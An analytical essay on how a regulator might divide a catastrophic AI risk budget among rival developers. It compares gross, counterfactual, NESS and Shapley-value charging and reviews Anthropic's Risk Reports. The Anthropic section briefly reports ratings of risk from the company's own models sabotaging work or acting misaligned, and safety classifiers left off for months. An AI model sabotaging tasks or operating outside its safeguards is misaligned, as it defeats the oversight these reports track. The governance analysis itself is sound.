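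Some philosophers argue that such acts do make a difference. In *Do I Make a Difference?*, Kagan (2011) imagines a butcher who orders chickens in crates of 25. A customer who buys one chicken will probably not affect the next order, but has a 1 in 25 chance of causing the butcher to order 25 more, so the expected effect is one chicken. Similarly, a developer can seldom be sure that attackers would do as well with a rival's model. If there is a 10% chance that neither rival's model would be good enough, the developer's counterfactual charge is 10% of 3%, or 0.3%. That is better than zero, but the three charges still sum to only 0.9%, just inside a 1% budget, when the real risk is 3%.

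Kagan also accepts that someone who judges acts only by their results would have no objection to a purchase that the customer knew would make no difference. For example, a customer who somehow knew that exactly 66 other people would buy chickens that day could buy the 67th without affecting the number of crates.

Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, argues that the expected effect can be tiny even when some uncertainty remains. In his example, Richard prints 20,000 paper T-shirts a month, has always sold between 14,000 and 16,000, and will print more only if sales go above 18,000. One more sale has almost no chance of triggering a larger print run. If attackers have a similar surplus of adequate models, a developer's expected contribution is also close to zero. Kagan's argument therefore can't be relied on to bring counterfactual charges near the total.

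The remaining argument, Parfit's appeal to groups, also has a weakness. In *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, Nefsky asks why an act that makes no difference should count as part of the group that does the harm. Each person can say that the harmful group consists of the others. Nefsky notes that Parfit later admitted that his rules for identifying the group excluded the very acts he wanted to include.

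Nefsky also considers the philosopher Christopher Kutz's theory that people share accountability for a result if each intends to do their part in a joint project. Rival AI companies have no such project, and neither do drivers whose cars together warm the climate. Accountability in Kutz's sense also does not amount to blame. If one picnicker spreads the blanket over a flower bed while the other fetches the drinks, the one fetching drinks may owe the gardener an apology, or even some compensation, without having done anything wrong.

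A risk budget may need only a weak kind of accountability. A regulator can count a company's model against the limit without first proving that the company acted wrongly.

### When each cause would have been enough

Lawyers face the same puzzle when they decide who caused an injury. Under the but-for test, neither X nor Y caused the man's death, because he would still have died if only one of them had been absent. Many legal scholars prefer the NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set") test. *The Utility of the NESS Test of Factual Causation in Scots Law* traces it to a 1985 article by the American legal scholar Richard Wright, who built on earlier work by H.L.A. Hart, Tony Honoré and J.L. Mackie.

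The test leaves out the duplicate cause. X's shot, the victim's position and a clear path for the bullet were together enough to kill the man, without counting Y's shot. Without X's shot, the other two conditions would not have been enough, so X's shot is a cause of the death. The same test shows that Y's shot is also a cause.

Fumerton and Kress (2001) report in *Causation and the Law* that most scholars consider Wright's analysis an improvement on Hart and Honoré's classic discussion. Wright (2021) says in *Identifying and Assigning Liability Among Multiple Legally Responsible Causes* that courts increasingly accept the analysis once they know about it, though the theory is his own. The article on Scots law was still arguing that the Scottish courts should consider it.

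GovAI applies the same idea to companies that compare themselves with competitors. In its example, a worker has had jobs at five asbestos mines, and exposure at any two is enough to cause mesothelioma, a cancer. Each mining company can say that the worker would have fallen ill anyway because the other four also failed to provide protection. GovAI says courts in some jurisdictions would still hold every company liable.

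The example is a strong objection to counterfactual charging, which would charge each mine nothing. But it is an equally strong objection to gross charging, which would also charge each mine nothing because no mine alone would have made the worker ill. The NESS test identifies all five companies as causes, because any two mines form a sufficient set in which both are necessary. Parfit's test is hard to apply here, because any four of the mines could have prevented the illness by protecting the worker, so there is no single smallest group.

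GovAI uses the example to warn companies about lawsuits and does not attempt a full legal analysis. It thinks the legal danger is greatest for a company that recognises a risk, adopts safeguards, and then weakens them because a competitor has weakened its own. Such a company would find it hard to argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm.

The NESS test can also be narrower than gross charging. Suppose terrorists plan an attack using one developer's model and don't use the other two. That model is a cause of the attack even if the terrorists would otherwise have used a rival's, but the unused models are not causes. If attackers were equally likely to choose any of the three, each developer's model would have a 1% chance a year of causing a catastrophe. These chances add up to 3%, the actual risk, whereas the gross charges add up to 9%.

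When a court finds several defendants liable for the same injury, it may hold them jointly and severally liable, which lets the victim demand full compensation from any one of them. If three companies together cause $3 million of damage, each is liable for the whole $3 million, much as gross charging counts the whole risk against every developer. But the damage is still counted only once, so the victim can recover $3 million in total, not $9 million. A company that has paid more than its share can usually seek a contribution from the others. The rule protects the victim from having to pursue every defendant, or from losing compensation because one has gone bankrupt.

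A different rule applies when nobody can tell which company's product did the damage. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), Judith Sindell sued several makers of DES, a synthetic hormone that doctors had prescribed to prevent miscarriages. She blamed her cancer on the DES her mother had taken during pregnancy, but could not identify which of around 200 manufacturers had made it. The California Supreme Court allowed her to sue the makers of a substantial share of the DES her mother might have taken. Each would pay damages in proportion to its market share, unless it proved that it had not made the pills her mother took.

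This approach, called market-share liability, deprives a company of the defence that somebody else's product could have caused the harm, which is what supporters of gross charging want. But the California court divided the damages, and in 1988 it confirmed that each manufacturer owes only its own share. The method would also need adjusting for AI. The manufacturers sold essentially the same drug, so a company with a tenth of the market had probably caused about a tenth of the injuries, but an AI company with few customers and poor safeguards might attract most of the attackers.

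### Charges that exceed the risk

A gross budget has no similar limit on recovery, which is a serious problem. In the version of the independent case where one shared flaw causes all the risk, the total risk is 1%, exactly what society has agreed to tolerate, but the gross charges sum to 3%. A regulator who compared that sum with the budget would conclude that the industry had used three times its allowance, and might shut down models that were within the limit. Charging chip suppliers and deployers for the same risk would inflate the sum further.

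Parfit would accept totals of this kind. If four people must all take part in a rescue to save 100 lives, he says that each of them saves 100 lives, with the help of the others. Their figures sum to 400, which is harmless if the purpose is to help each person decide whether to take part. But the overcounting matters in a budget, because someone has to add up the entries.

A defender of gross charging can avoid adding up the charges by giving each developer its own ceiling. But a ceiling of 1% each is too high, as the independent case showed. Lowering it to a third of a percent would keep the total within the budget in both the independent and substitute cases. But if the risks overlapped completely, the industry could use only a third of the risk society allows. A fourth developer would require an even lower ceiling for everyone. In the joint case no ceiling would work, because every gross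 charge is zero.

A developer can calculate its gross charge without knowing anything about its rivals, but a regulator needs to know how many rivals there are and how their risks interact to turn the charges into a budget. Defenders of gross charging can reply that a regulator who doesn't know this should choose the strict ceiling, because using too little of the budget delays some of the benefits of AI, while using too much could cause an irreversible catastrophe. That seems reasonable for the worst risks, although a ceiling that is too strict can deter useful work.

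Gross charging can also disadvantage newcomers. Suppose a fourth developer wants to enter the substitute case with a model as dangerous as each of the other three. The total risk would stay at 3%, but the sum of the gross charges would rise from 9% to 12%. If the regulator turns the newcomer away and leaves the others alone, nobody is safer and the three existing companies face one fewer competitor.

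The obvious reply is that the regulator should act against the other three developers too. The actual risk is already three times the budget, and a gross rule that applied to everyone would stop all four. The newcomer also makes the risk harder to remove, since four developers would now have to fix their models instead of three, and the counterfactual charge does not count this added difficulty.

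An example of Parfit's partly supports treating the newcomer like the rest. A thousand people each pour a pint of water into a cart for wounded men in the desert, and fill it. A latecomer adds another pint, and a pint spills. The men would have had just as much water if any one of the 1,001 people had not contributed, so having no effect doesn't set the latecomer apart. Parfit thinks the others were right to pour because they had good reason to believe that their water would help, but the latecomer knew that the cart was full and so had no reason to add more. A newcomer to the AI market might likewise say that the full 3% was already there when it arrived, but the existing developers know the same about one another whenever they keep their models on sale.

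A safer newcomer is a harder case. If its model would pose a 0.5% risk alone, a regulator who adds up gross charges would still reject it, because the existing developers have used up the budget. It would be much more sensible to set a 1% ceiling for each developer, which would admit the newcomer and stop the three existing companies. Gross charging works better here as a condition for entering the market than as a charge added to a shared total.

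Even if every developer is responsible for the harm, it doesn't follow that each should be charged for all of it. Wright treats whether someone's conduct contributed to an injury as a separate question from legal responsibility and final liability. Parfit's argument and the NESS test both show that a developer can't dismiss its part in a harm by pointing out that others would have caused it anyway, but they don't determine whether to charge the developer 3%, 1% or some other amount.

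The best defence of the full 3% rests on the total risk rather than on blame. As long as the other developers' presence doesn't make the world safer, the total risk is at least as high as the largest gross charge. A single developer with a gross charge of 3% therefore breaks a 1% budget, however careful its rivals are, and a regulator can establish this by examining that developer alone.

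## The case for dividing the total by Shapley value

A regulator could charge each of the three developers in the substitute case 1%, so that the charges sum to the actual 3%. An equal split is obvious when the developers are identical, but the regulator needs a rule when they differ, or when some models are interchangeable and others are dangerous only in combination. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published a rule that covers all such cases. He devised it to divide the value that players in a game produce together, but the same arithmetic can divide a harm.

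### Averaging over every order of arrival

If the developers entered an empty market one at a time, each would add some risk on arrival. The rule charges each developer the average of the risk it would add across every possible order of entry. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described this average as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random".

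Three developers, A, B and C, can arrive in six orders. In the substitute case, whoever comes first creates the whole 3% risk and the other two add nothing.

| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| A, C, B | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| B, A, C | 0% | 3% | 0% |
| B, C, A | 0% | 3% | 0% |
| C, A, B | 0% | 0% | 3% |
| C, B, A | 0% | 0% | 3% |
| Average | 1% | 1% | 1% |

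In the joint case, the last developer to arrive completes the dangerous combination and adds the whole 3%. Each developer comes last in two of the six orders, so each again has a share of 1%. In the independent case, the first to arrive adds 1%, the second 0.99% and the third about 0.98%, which gives each developer a share of 0.99%. The shares sum to the total risk in all three cases.

The general formula, with n for the number of developers and |S| for the number in group S, is:

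Shapley share of i = sum, over every group S without i, of [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

The exclamation mark means a factorial (3! is 3 × 2 × 1), and the fraction is the proportion of orders in which the members of S, and no one else, arrive before i. With three developers, the gross charge and the counterfactual charge each get a weight of one third. The remaining third goes to the average of what the developer adds when only one of its two rivals is present. So the Shapley share is partly a compromise between the two charges.

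The Shapley value also works where gross and counterfactual charging both fail. In GovAI's asbestos example, any two of the five mines are enough to cause the illness, and both charges are zero for every mine. The Shapley value considers every order in which the mines could be added, and in each order the illness results once the second mine is added. Each mine is second in a fifth of the orders, so each bears a fifth of the harm.

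The rule also charges a safer newcomer less than gross charging does. Suppose a fourth developer joins the substitute case with a model that would pose a 0.5% risk alone, and attackers always use the most dangerous model they can get. The newcomer adds risk only if it arrives first, which happens in a quarter of the orders, so its share is 0.125%. The other three have shares of about 0.96% each.

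### Four axioms

Shapley did not simply propose the averaging procedure and hope that people would find it fair. The rule follows from four conditions, or axioms:

- The shares sum to the total (efficiency).
- Two developers that add the same risk to every group pay the same (symmetry).
- A developer that adds nothing to any group pays nothing (the null-player axiom).
- If the total is the sum of two separate risks, each developer's share is the sum of its shares of the two (additivity).

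The Shapley value is the only rule that meets all four axioms. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Shapley value* gives Shapley's original version, which had three axioms because one combined efficiency with the null-player condition.

The proof starts by splitting any pattern of risk into a sum of joint risks, each of which arises only if every member of a particular group takes part. Some of these components may be negative. For each component, outsiders are charged nothing by the null-player axiom, and members are charged equal shares by symmetry and efficiency. By additivity, a developer's total charge is the sum of its charges for the components. In the substitute case, the components are 3% for each developer alone, minus 3% for each pair (because two interchangeable models are no worse than one), and plus 3% for all three together. Developer A is charged its own 3%, minus 1.5% for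 each of its two pairs, plus 1% for the group of three, which comes to 1%, as before.

Additivity is the axiom people are most likely to question, because it is more a mathematical convenience than a principle of fairness. Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, showed that it is enough to apply the axioms to the game at hand and to the games built by adding and subtracting its subgames, in which only some of the players take part. One can also replace additivity with the requirement that a developer's share depend only on what it adds to each group, which leads to the same rule when combined with efficiency and symmetry.

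Someone who rejects both conditions can choose a different way to divide the total. *Consistent Allocation of Emission Responsibility in Fossil Fuel Supply Chains* proposes using the nucleolus to assign Canadian energy projects a share of the emissions from earlier in the supply chain, which a regulator could compare with a threshold for rejecting a project. Roughly, the nucleolus minimizes the largest complaint that any group could have about its combined charge. Its charges also sum to the total, and it treats equals equally and charges null players nothing. The Shapley value therefore isn't the only reasonable way to divide a risk, although the two rules agree when all the developers are alike.

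Symmetry treats two developers as equals if their models add the same risk, even if one was careless and the other took every available precaution. *Governing AI Agents* (2025), a work of legal scholarship, suggests dividing liability for harm from AI agents by each party's ability to prevent the harm beforehand and its resources to remedy it afterwards, neither of which the Shapley formula takes into account.

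### Charging by the real order of arrival

A simpler method would charge developers in the order they actually arrived. In the substitute case, the first developer would be charged 3% and later ones nothing. In the joint case, the first two would be charged nothing and the third 3%. These charges also always sum to the total, and a regulator wouldn't have to consider the five other orders in which the developers could have arrived. It is also somewhat reasonable to say that the first company made a safe world dangerous.

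But if two companies released equally dangerous models a week apart, the first would be charged 3% and the second nothing. The regulator would also have to decide what to do if the first company left the market. The other companies would keep the risk at 3%, but nobody would be charged for it unless one of them inherited the first company's charge.

Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, a post from a debate within the effective altruism movement, criticises the same habit in charity. In one example, a government builds vaccination clinics that few people use, and a charity then sends out reminders that bring people in. Under Shapley's rule, each party's share of the credit doesn't depend on who came first. Without that rule, it is tempting to credit whoever came second with all the extra vaccinations, which here means the charity but would mean the government if it had built the clinics after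 the charity was ready.

For AI, that answer is persuasive when companies develop similar models at about the same time. It is less persuasive when one company knowingly creates a danger that nobody else was close to creating, and others follow years later.

### Banks and greenhouse gases

Financial regulators had a similar problem after the 2008 crisis. They wanted to limit the risk to the whole banking system, but could only impose rules on individual banks. Tarashev, Borio and Tsatsaronis (2009), in *The systemic importance of financial institutions*, proposed dividing the system's risk by Shapley value, so that regulators could set capital requirements or insurance premiums according to each bank's share.

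They tried the method on 20 large international institutions, using data from the end of 2007 on the institutions' size, their probability of default and how closely their fortunes moved together. They divided up the average loss in the worst 0.2% of outcomes. No single characteristic predicted an institution's share well. The largest institution contributed the most, but the fourth-largest contributor was among the smallest and the least exposed to common shocks. It ranked so high because it was comparatively likely to fail. In a simplified system of ten institutions that differed only in size, the largest was about five times as big as the smallest but had nearly ten times the share. A charge in proportion to size would have been lower than the Shapley share both for that fourth-largest contributor and for the largest institution in the simplified system.

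Shapley shares depend heavily on how risk is defined. When Tarashev and colleagues made half the banks in a simplified system more exposed to common shocks, those banks' combined share rose from 44% to about 60%, because banks that fail together cause larger losses. With AI developers, a common cause can instead lower the shares. Three developers with independent 1% risks have a total risk of 2.97%, or 0.99% each. If all three risks came from one flaw in shared technology, the total would be 1%, or 0.33% each. The results differ because the banking measure includes the size of losses, while the risk budget includes only whether a catastrophe happens. A regulator who thought that simultaneous failures of several AI systems would be much worse than one failure would have to include that in the measure of risk before dividing the total.

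In climate research, *Methane and the Warming Blame Game* (2025) compares all three ways of charging by dividing the warming between 1850 and 2022 among 14 groups of countries, plus international aviation and shipping. Researchers usually run a climate model without one country's emissions and measure how much less warming there is, which is counterfactual charging. They can also run the model with only that country's emissions, which is gross charging. The two methods give different results because each tonne of methane traps more heat when there is less methane already in the air, so emitters resemble substitutes in that respect.

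Leaving out one group at a time produced shares that summed to about 3% less than the total warming. Counting each group alone gives a sum that is too high. The Shapley shares matched the total exactly in all 256 of the study's versions of the climate model. An earlier study had corrected for the missing 3% by raising every country's share by 3%. But for countries and groups with high methane emissions, such as New Zealand and Uruguay, leaving out one group at a time understated their contribution by 8% to 14%, so a uniform increase would still undercharge them. Rescaling can't work for interchangeable AI models, because no multiplier turns three charges of zero into a total of 3%.

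Other researchers have used the Shapley value to divide emissions among parties that need one another. *Incentives and Emission Responsibility Allocation in Supply Chains* reallocates a supply chain's emissions among its firms so that the shares sum to the total. *Deep Learning-Accelerated Shapley Value for Fair Allocation in Power Systems* (2025) divides a power grid's emissions between electricity generators and users, on the grounds that demand ultimately causes generation. The method values each possible group using a standard engineering calculation of which power stations would run and how much carbon dioxide they would emit.

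### Worlds that never existed

Nobody has an equivalent model of AI catastrophes. With three developers, the formula requires v(S) for seven groups, and only the group of all three exists. The twelve companies that GovAI counts as having safety frameworks form 4,095 possible groups. A computer can handle that many (20 banks form more than a million), but somebody has to supply the assumptions behind the values. Because the Shapley share includes both the gross and the counterfactual charge, it has the measurement problems of both, and it also requires values for the groups of intermediate size.

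Those assumptions can change the shares even when everyone agrees on the total. Drehmann and Tarashev (2011), in *Measuring the systemic importance of interconnected banks*, compared two ways of valuing groups of banks that lend to one another. The first keeps each bank's losses as they are in the full system, even when the group leaves out some of the banks that caused them. The second recalculates the losses for each group, assuming that the remaining banks replace their loans to absent banks with a risk-free asset and their borrowing from absent banks with borrowing from outside the system.

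The two methods both use Shapley's rule to divide the same total, but they can differ on which bank is the most dangerous. The first assigns the risk of a loan to the lender, while the second splits it between lender and borrower. In a simplified system of nine banks, the best-connected bank borrows from four others. Its share of the risk under the first method is 0.64% of the system's size, slightly less than the 0.66% for each of its lenders. Under the second method its share is 0.90%, against 0.56% for each lender.

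A regulator of AI companies would have to make similar assumptions for every group of companies about where the absent companies' customers would go and how capable the remaining models would be. Each company would presumably argue for the assumptions that shift more of the risk to its rivals.

These questions are easier for systems of several AI agents working together, because an engineer can remove one agent and run the system again, which a regulator can't do with a company. AI researchers have begun to use Shapley values in such systems. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) uses them to distribute credit among language-model agents, with negative values for agents that make the result worse. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses them to allocate responsibility for an outcome, and then works out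 which strategies agents would choose if they cared about both their reward and their responsibility.

*Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) is closer to the problem of charging companies, because it assigns responsibility to the parties that build and deploy an AI agent. But it traces causes back from an observed harm, while a risk budget has to divide harms that haven't happened.

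The estimation problem can be partly avoided. If the developers are alike, symmetry and efficiency imply equal shares, so the regulator needs to know only the total and the number of developers. Estimates for smaller groups matter only to the extent that developers differ. Tarashev and colleagues also suggest sorting institutions into a few broad categories instead of relying on exact figures. And because the Shapley value is additive, a regulator who is unsure which model of the risk is right can calculate the shares under each and take a weighted average.

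However, a Shapley share doesn't show how much risk stopping one developer would remove. Each developer's share is 1% in both the substitute case and the joint case, although stopping one developer removes none of the risk in the first and all of it in the second. Averaging the gross and counterfactual charges hides this difference, which is visible when the two are reported separately.

### More companies, smaller shares

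In the substitute case, if the number of developers grows from three to ten, each share falls from 1% to 0.3%, although the total risk is still 3% and no model has become safer. Sempere gives a similar example in which ten people each copy and release OpenAI's GPT-2, and the first release does all the damage. Each person's counterfactual harm is zero, and each person's Shapley share is a tenth of the damage. Sempere presents this as a success for the rule, and it is better than charging everyone zero, but with a thousand people each share would be only a thousandth of the damage.

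The dilution is dangerous if a regulator compares each share with a fixed limit. Against a 1% limit, ten developers with shares of 0.3% would all pass easily, and even the original three would just pass. Adding up the shares would show that the industry had exceeded its budget, but their sum is the total risk, which the regulator had to estimate before dividing it. So Shapley shares can only help a regulator decide how to divide the excess, not find out whether there is one.

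A developer's share also rises when its rivals become safer. If one of the three developers makes its model harmless, the other two are charged 1.5% each, and if a second does the same, the last is charged 3%. The last developer's charge has then tripled although it changed nothing, which is a milder form of the instability that gross charging avoids.

A company may also be able to change its charge by reorganising. If one of the three developers in the substitute case splits into two firms, each with a model as dangerous as before, the four firms each have a share of 0.75%. Each new firm is charged less than the old company's 1%, so the split helps if the regulator applies a 1% limit to each firm separately. But the two firms' combined charge rises to 1.5%. If the charge is a fee, the company would do better to merge with a rival, since the merged company would be charged 1.5%, while the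 two separate companies were charged 2% in total.

In the joint case, a firm can reduce its total charge by splitting. Suppose A splits into two firms, either of which can supply what A used to contribute to the dangerous combination. Each of these firms adds risk only if it arrives after B and C but before the other, which happens in two of the 24 possible orders. Their combined charge is then 0.5% instead of A's 1%, and B and C are charged 1.25% each. Sempere's version divides credit for filling a job worth 100 units. With one qualified applicant, the applicant and the employer get 50 units each. With three interchangeable applicants, the employer gets 75, and the applicants get about 8 each, or 25 between them.

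Ideally, a group's share would equal the sum of its members' shares however they organised themselves. Shapley's rule doesn't have that property. Sempere (2020), in *Shapley Values II*, accepts that this is a real defect and that no other rule can avoid it without breaking one of the four axioms, since Shapley's is the only rule that satisfies them all.

The usual remedy is to fix the list of players in advance. For AI, a regulator could treat all firms under common ownership as a single developer, which would undo both kinds of split. Sempere is reluctant to rely on such a list because it is often unclear what should count as one agent. A subsidiary is easy to classify, but it is harder to classify a company that fine-tunes another's open model or one in which a rival holds a large stake. Common ownership rules also don't address real mergers or new competitors.

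The number of firms can affect the shares without distorting them. In another of the simplified banking systems that Tarashev and colleagues studied, a group of banks made up 60% of the system. When the group consisted of 25 small banks instead of five larger ones, with the same combined size, its share of the risk fell from 57.2% to 31.9%. Small banks that can fail separately do less damage in the worst outcomes. The total risk also fell, but only by about 6%. A software company that splits in two and keeps selling the same model hasn't spread its risk in this way.

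### Whether a fair share is a guide to action

In a 2019 post, Sempere recommends using Shapley values to make decisions as well as to assign credit. In one example, Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. One project costs $2,000 and produces 15 units of benefit, and two others cost $1,000 each and produce 10 units each. If Alice and Bob both fund the expensive project, each can claim a counterfactual impact of 15, because the project would have failed without either of them. If they fund one cheap project each, they produce 20 units in total, but each can claim only 10. Donors who maximise their counterfactual impact will therefore choose the worse result. Their Shapley values are 7.5 each for the expensive project and 10 each for the cheap ones, so maximising Shapley value leads them to the better result.

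Critics replied that this works only while both donors are still deciding. If Bob has already paid $1,000 towards the expensive project, Alice can produce 15 units by completing it or 10 by funding something else. If she compares her half share of 7.5 units with 10, she will fund the other project and do less good. Defenders answered that Bob is no longer a player once he has paid, so Alice should treat his money as given. With only one player left, her Shapley value equals her counterfactual impact.

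That reply defends the rule for donors, but it would undermine a risk budget. If a regulator treated every model already on the market as background, a newcomer to the substitute case would be charged nothing. Each existing developer could ask for the same treatment at its next review, and all the charges would return to zero.

The disagreement continues. *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* calls the Shapley value "indisputably correct" when people cooperate. *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* (2026) sides with Parfit, arguing that people who can save lives only by acting together should each count all the lives saved rather than a share.

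One example from the debate counts against both methods. Three teams could each try to develop a vaccine, at a cost of 2 units and with an independent 50% chance of success. A vaccine is worth 8 units, and a second successful one adds nothing. The expected net benefit is 2 units if one or two teams try, but only 1 unit if all three do. If all three try, each team's Shapley value is a third of a unit. If a positive share is enough to persuade a team to go ahead, all three will, which is one too many. A team using counterfactual reasoning would correctly stay out if the other two were going ahead, because joining them would reduce the net benefit by 1 unit. But if every team assumes that the other two will go ahead, all three stay out and there is no vaccine. The teams would do best to agree on who should try.

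The race between three AI developers shows that a developer's Shapley share can be very different from the effect of removing that developer. When one developer is much more careful than the other two, its share is about 8 percentage points and its rivals' shares are about 34 points each. This ranking is sensible, and a regulator who removed one of the careless developers would reduce the total risk from about 76% to about 67%. But if the careful developer left, the total would rise by about 10 points rather than fall by 8, so its counterfactual charge is negative.

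## The case for reporting both figures and fixing the baseline

A developer could report its gross and counterfactual charges side by side instead of averaging them. In the substitute case, each developer would report a gross charge of 3% and a counterfactual charge of zero. When the gross charge is much larger, rivals could create the same danger, so stopping one developer would achieve little. When the counterfactual charge is larger, the danger depends on several suppliers, so stopping any one of them would help.

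Reporting both figures is not much use if the developer can choose the baseline. A developer can shrink its reported contribution without changing its model by choosing a more dangerous world as the baseline. The position therefore also includes fixing the baseline at a date or state that no developer can alter.

### Anthropic's two figures

Anthropic has adopted the first half of this proposal, reporting both figures. It publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Under version 3.4 of its policy, it must acknowledge when it thinks its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from other developers' models.

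The company has more duties if it judges the industry-wide risk to be high and justifies going ahead partly on the grounds that it adds little to that risk. It must compare its capabilities and safeguards with those of its competitors and explain how the comparison affected its assessment. It must also set out any benefits of continuing and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the marginal argument plays "a major role" in the decision, the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the Risk Report. Otherwise the chief executive and the official responsible for the policy make the decision and then inform the board and the trust.

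Anthropic defines marginal risk analysis as an argument that its own risks are relatively lower given "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". The word "unavoidably" is open to question. In the substitute case, no company can avoid the risk from the other two on its own, but the three could avoid all of it together.

Anthropic's first *Risk Report* (February 2026) explained the other figure, absolute risk, as the level that would exist across the industry "if all AI developers had models and practices similar to ours". This puts a number on the old moral question of what would happen if everybody behaved the same way, so despite its name it is neither the developer's gross charge nor the actual total.

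In the substitute case, the answer is 3%, the same as the gross charge. In the independent case, it is 2.97%, almost three times the gross charge, because three companies with the same practices would each carry a 1% risk. The question is therefore a good test of a company's practices, and a company can't pass it by pointing to its rivals.

It can't replace an estimate of the actual total, however. If one developer in the substitute case makes its model harmless and the other two don't, its marginal risk and its absolute risk in this sense are both zero. Both figures are accurate and flattering, but the public still faces a 3% risk. A regulator that collected only these two numbers from that developer would not learn that the industry's total risk was three times its budget.

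### Three situations involving competitors

An appendix to the policy has three commitments that depend on what competitors do. Two of them apply to "highly capable" models, which can automate or dramatically accelerate AI research.

- **Anthropic is ahead.** If it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and deployment until it has one or no longer believes it has a significant lead.
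- **Competitors are careful.** If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument of this kind, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall level of risk reduction, and will delay until it can.
- **A competitor finds a better safeguard.** If the safeguard is a significant improvement and Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost, the company will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

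In the first two situations, Anthropic's counterfactual charge is close to its gross charge, because no rival poses the same danger. The promises to delay therefore apply where the two charges hardly differ, but not in the substitute case, where a rival has an equally capable model and poor safeguards. The second commitment requires evidence about all the relevant competitors, so one careless competitor is enough to suspend it.

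That follows from the collective-action argument, and Anthropic is open about it. The company says it would also strongly consider pausing in other circumstances, and that it will often lack the information to tell whether one of the three situations has arisen.

GovAI points out that this reverses the starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with demanding safeguards for future models and could lower them if competitors did less. It now begins with weaker safeguards and strengthens them if competitors do more or if it has a clear lead. The two policies would lead to much the same safeguards if companies could see what their rivals were doing. A company that can't see this keeps the safeguards it started with, which are weaker under the new policy.

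### What the Risk Reports have found

In February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research and development as very low. It rated the risks of sabotage by its own models and of help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". It rated the risk of help with novel weapons of this type as low, with substantial uncertainty. The company concluded that its work passed a cost-benefit test for society, because the risks were low and continuing kept it in a position to do several beneficial things. This argument did not depend on how dangerous its rivals were.

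The second report followed on 14 August and covered the period to 15 July. Anthropic raised its rating for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, the category that had previously been called sabotage, from very low to low. It cited recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The security blog rud.is, in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), also gives the rating for automated research as low, held with noticeably less conviction because models now do too well on the company's best tests for the results to be informative. (The blog treats that rating as unchanged, although the February report had it at very low.)

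The other increase that rud.is found was for known types of chemical and biological weapons, although the new rating was still no higher than low. Anthropic runs classifiers that are supposed to block help with such weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company left them off for a large set of contractors' conversations between May 2025 and April 2026. Anthropic had not noticed the gap when it wrote the February report, and it has since downgraded that report's verdict. It was wrong about its own safeguards for eleven months, which is a reason to doubt any company's estimate of a rival's.

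In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August document, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes Anthropic's decision to assess both the absolute risk and the marginal risk "given everyone else exists". The approval rule for marginal arguments probably did not apply. Anthropic must provide the extra analysis of competitors only when it considers the industry-wide risk high, and none of its published ratings was above low.

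So Anthropic's own rating decides whether the stricter procedure applies. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, examined the February section on automated research with access to some unpublished material and concluded in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic had not adequately supported its rating of very low. The trust has been able to request an external review since April 2026, but Mowshowitz notes that it did not request one for the August report.

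The ratings are also words rather than numbers, so nobody can subtract "low" from a 1% budget or tell whether a move from "very low" to "low" used up a hundredth of it or half.

### Two figures and no decision

GovAI at first reacted rather negatively to the third version of the policy, mainly because Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause, but became more favourable on closer reading. Its researchers think that Risk Reports let Anthropic announce that the industry's risk is unacceptably high even if Anthropic decides to carry on, and they knew of no other frontier company that explained such decisions in a structured way. They also think it is better for Anthropic to be honest about its constraints than to retain a commitment that nobody expects it to honour. If Anthropic had kept the pause commitment along with its old escape clause, it would have had a reason to argue that its marginal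 risk was small even when it wasn't.

Their objections are mostly about enforcement. A pause would have been a credible signal that the company took the danger seriously, and a report that justifies deployment despite finding an unacceptable risk won't provoke the same reaction. Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, which GovAI calls "grading its own homework". The policy requires an outside review only if the trust asks for one, or if a report covers a highly capable model and omits a significant amount of information. GovAI suggests that Anthropic could have added unconditional promises that are easy to keep, such as getting board approval before it deploys any model above a certain capability level. It also worries that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the new reports.

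The substitute case shows that reporting both figures achieves little by itself. Each of the three developers publishes an absolute risk of 3% and a marginal risk of zero, says it would prefer stricter rules for everyone, obtains the necessary approvals and continues. All three have complied fully, yet the risk is still three times the budget. The public at least knows about this risk, which it would not if the developers had reported only their marginal figures.

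Mowshowitz similarly complains that Anthropic, in the August report, concedes versions of several objections but doesn't change its conclusions. He also expects that if a frontier company's model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, the company will change the threshold or find another way round it. He would rather companies honour a threshold even when they think a particular case shouldn't count. A rule for deciding what to do with the two figures would have to hold up when companies are tempted to change or avoid it in the same way.

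### Freezing the baseline

Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, describe two baselines that a company might compare a model against. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, such as one with only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available. They reviewed developers' safety policies and found that companies were inconsistent in specifying which baseline they used. A reader told that a model adds "little risk" therefore may not know whether the company compared it with a search engine or with its most dangerous competitor.

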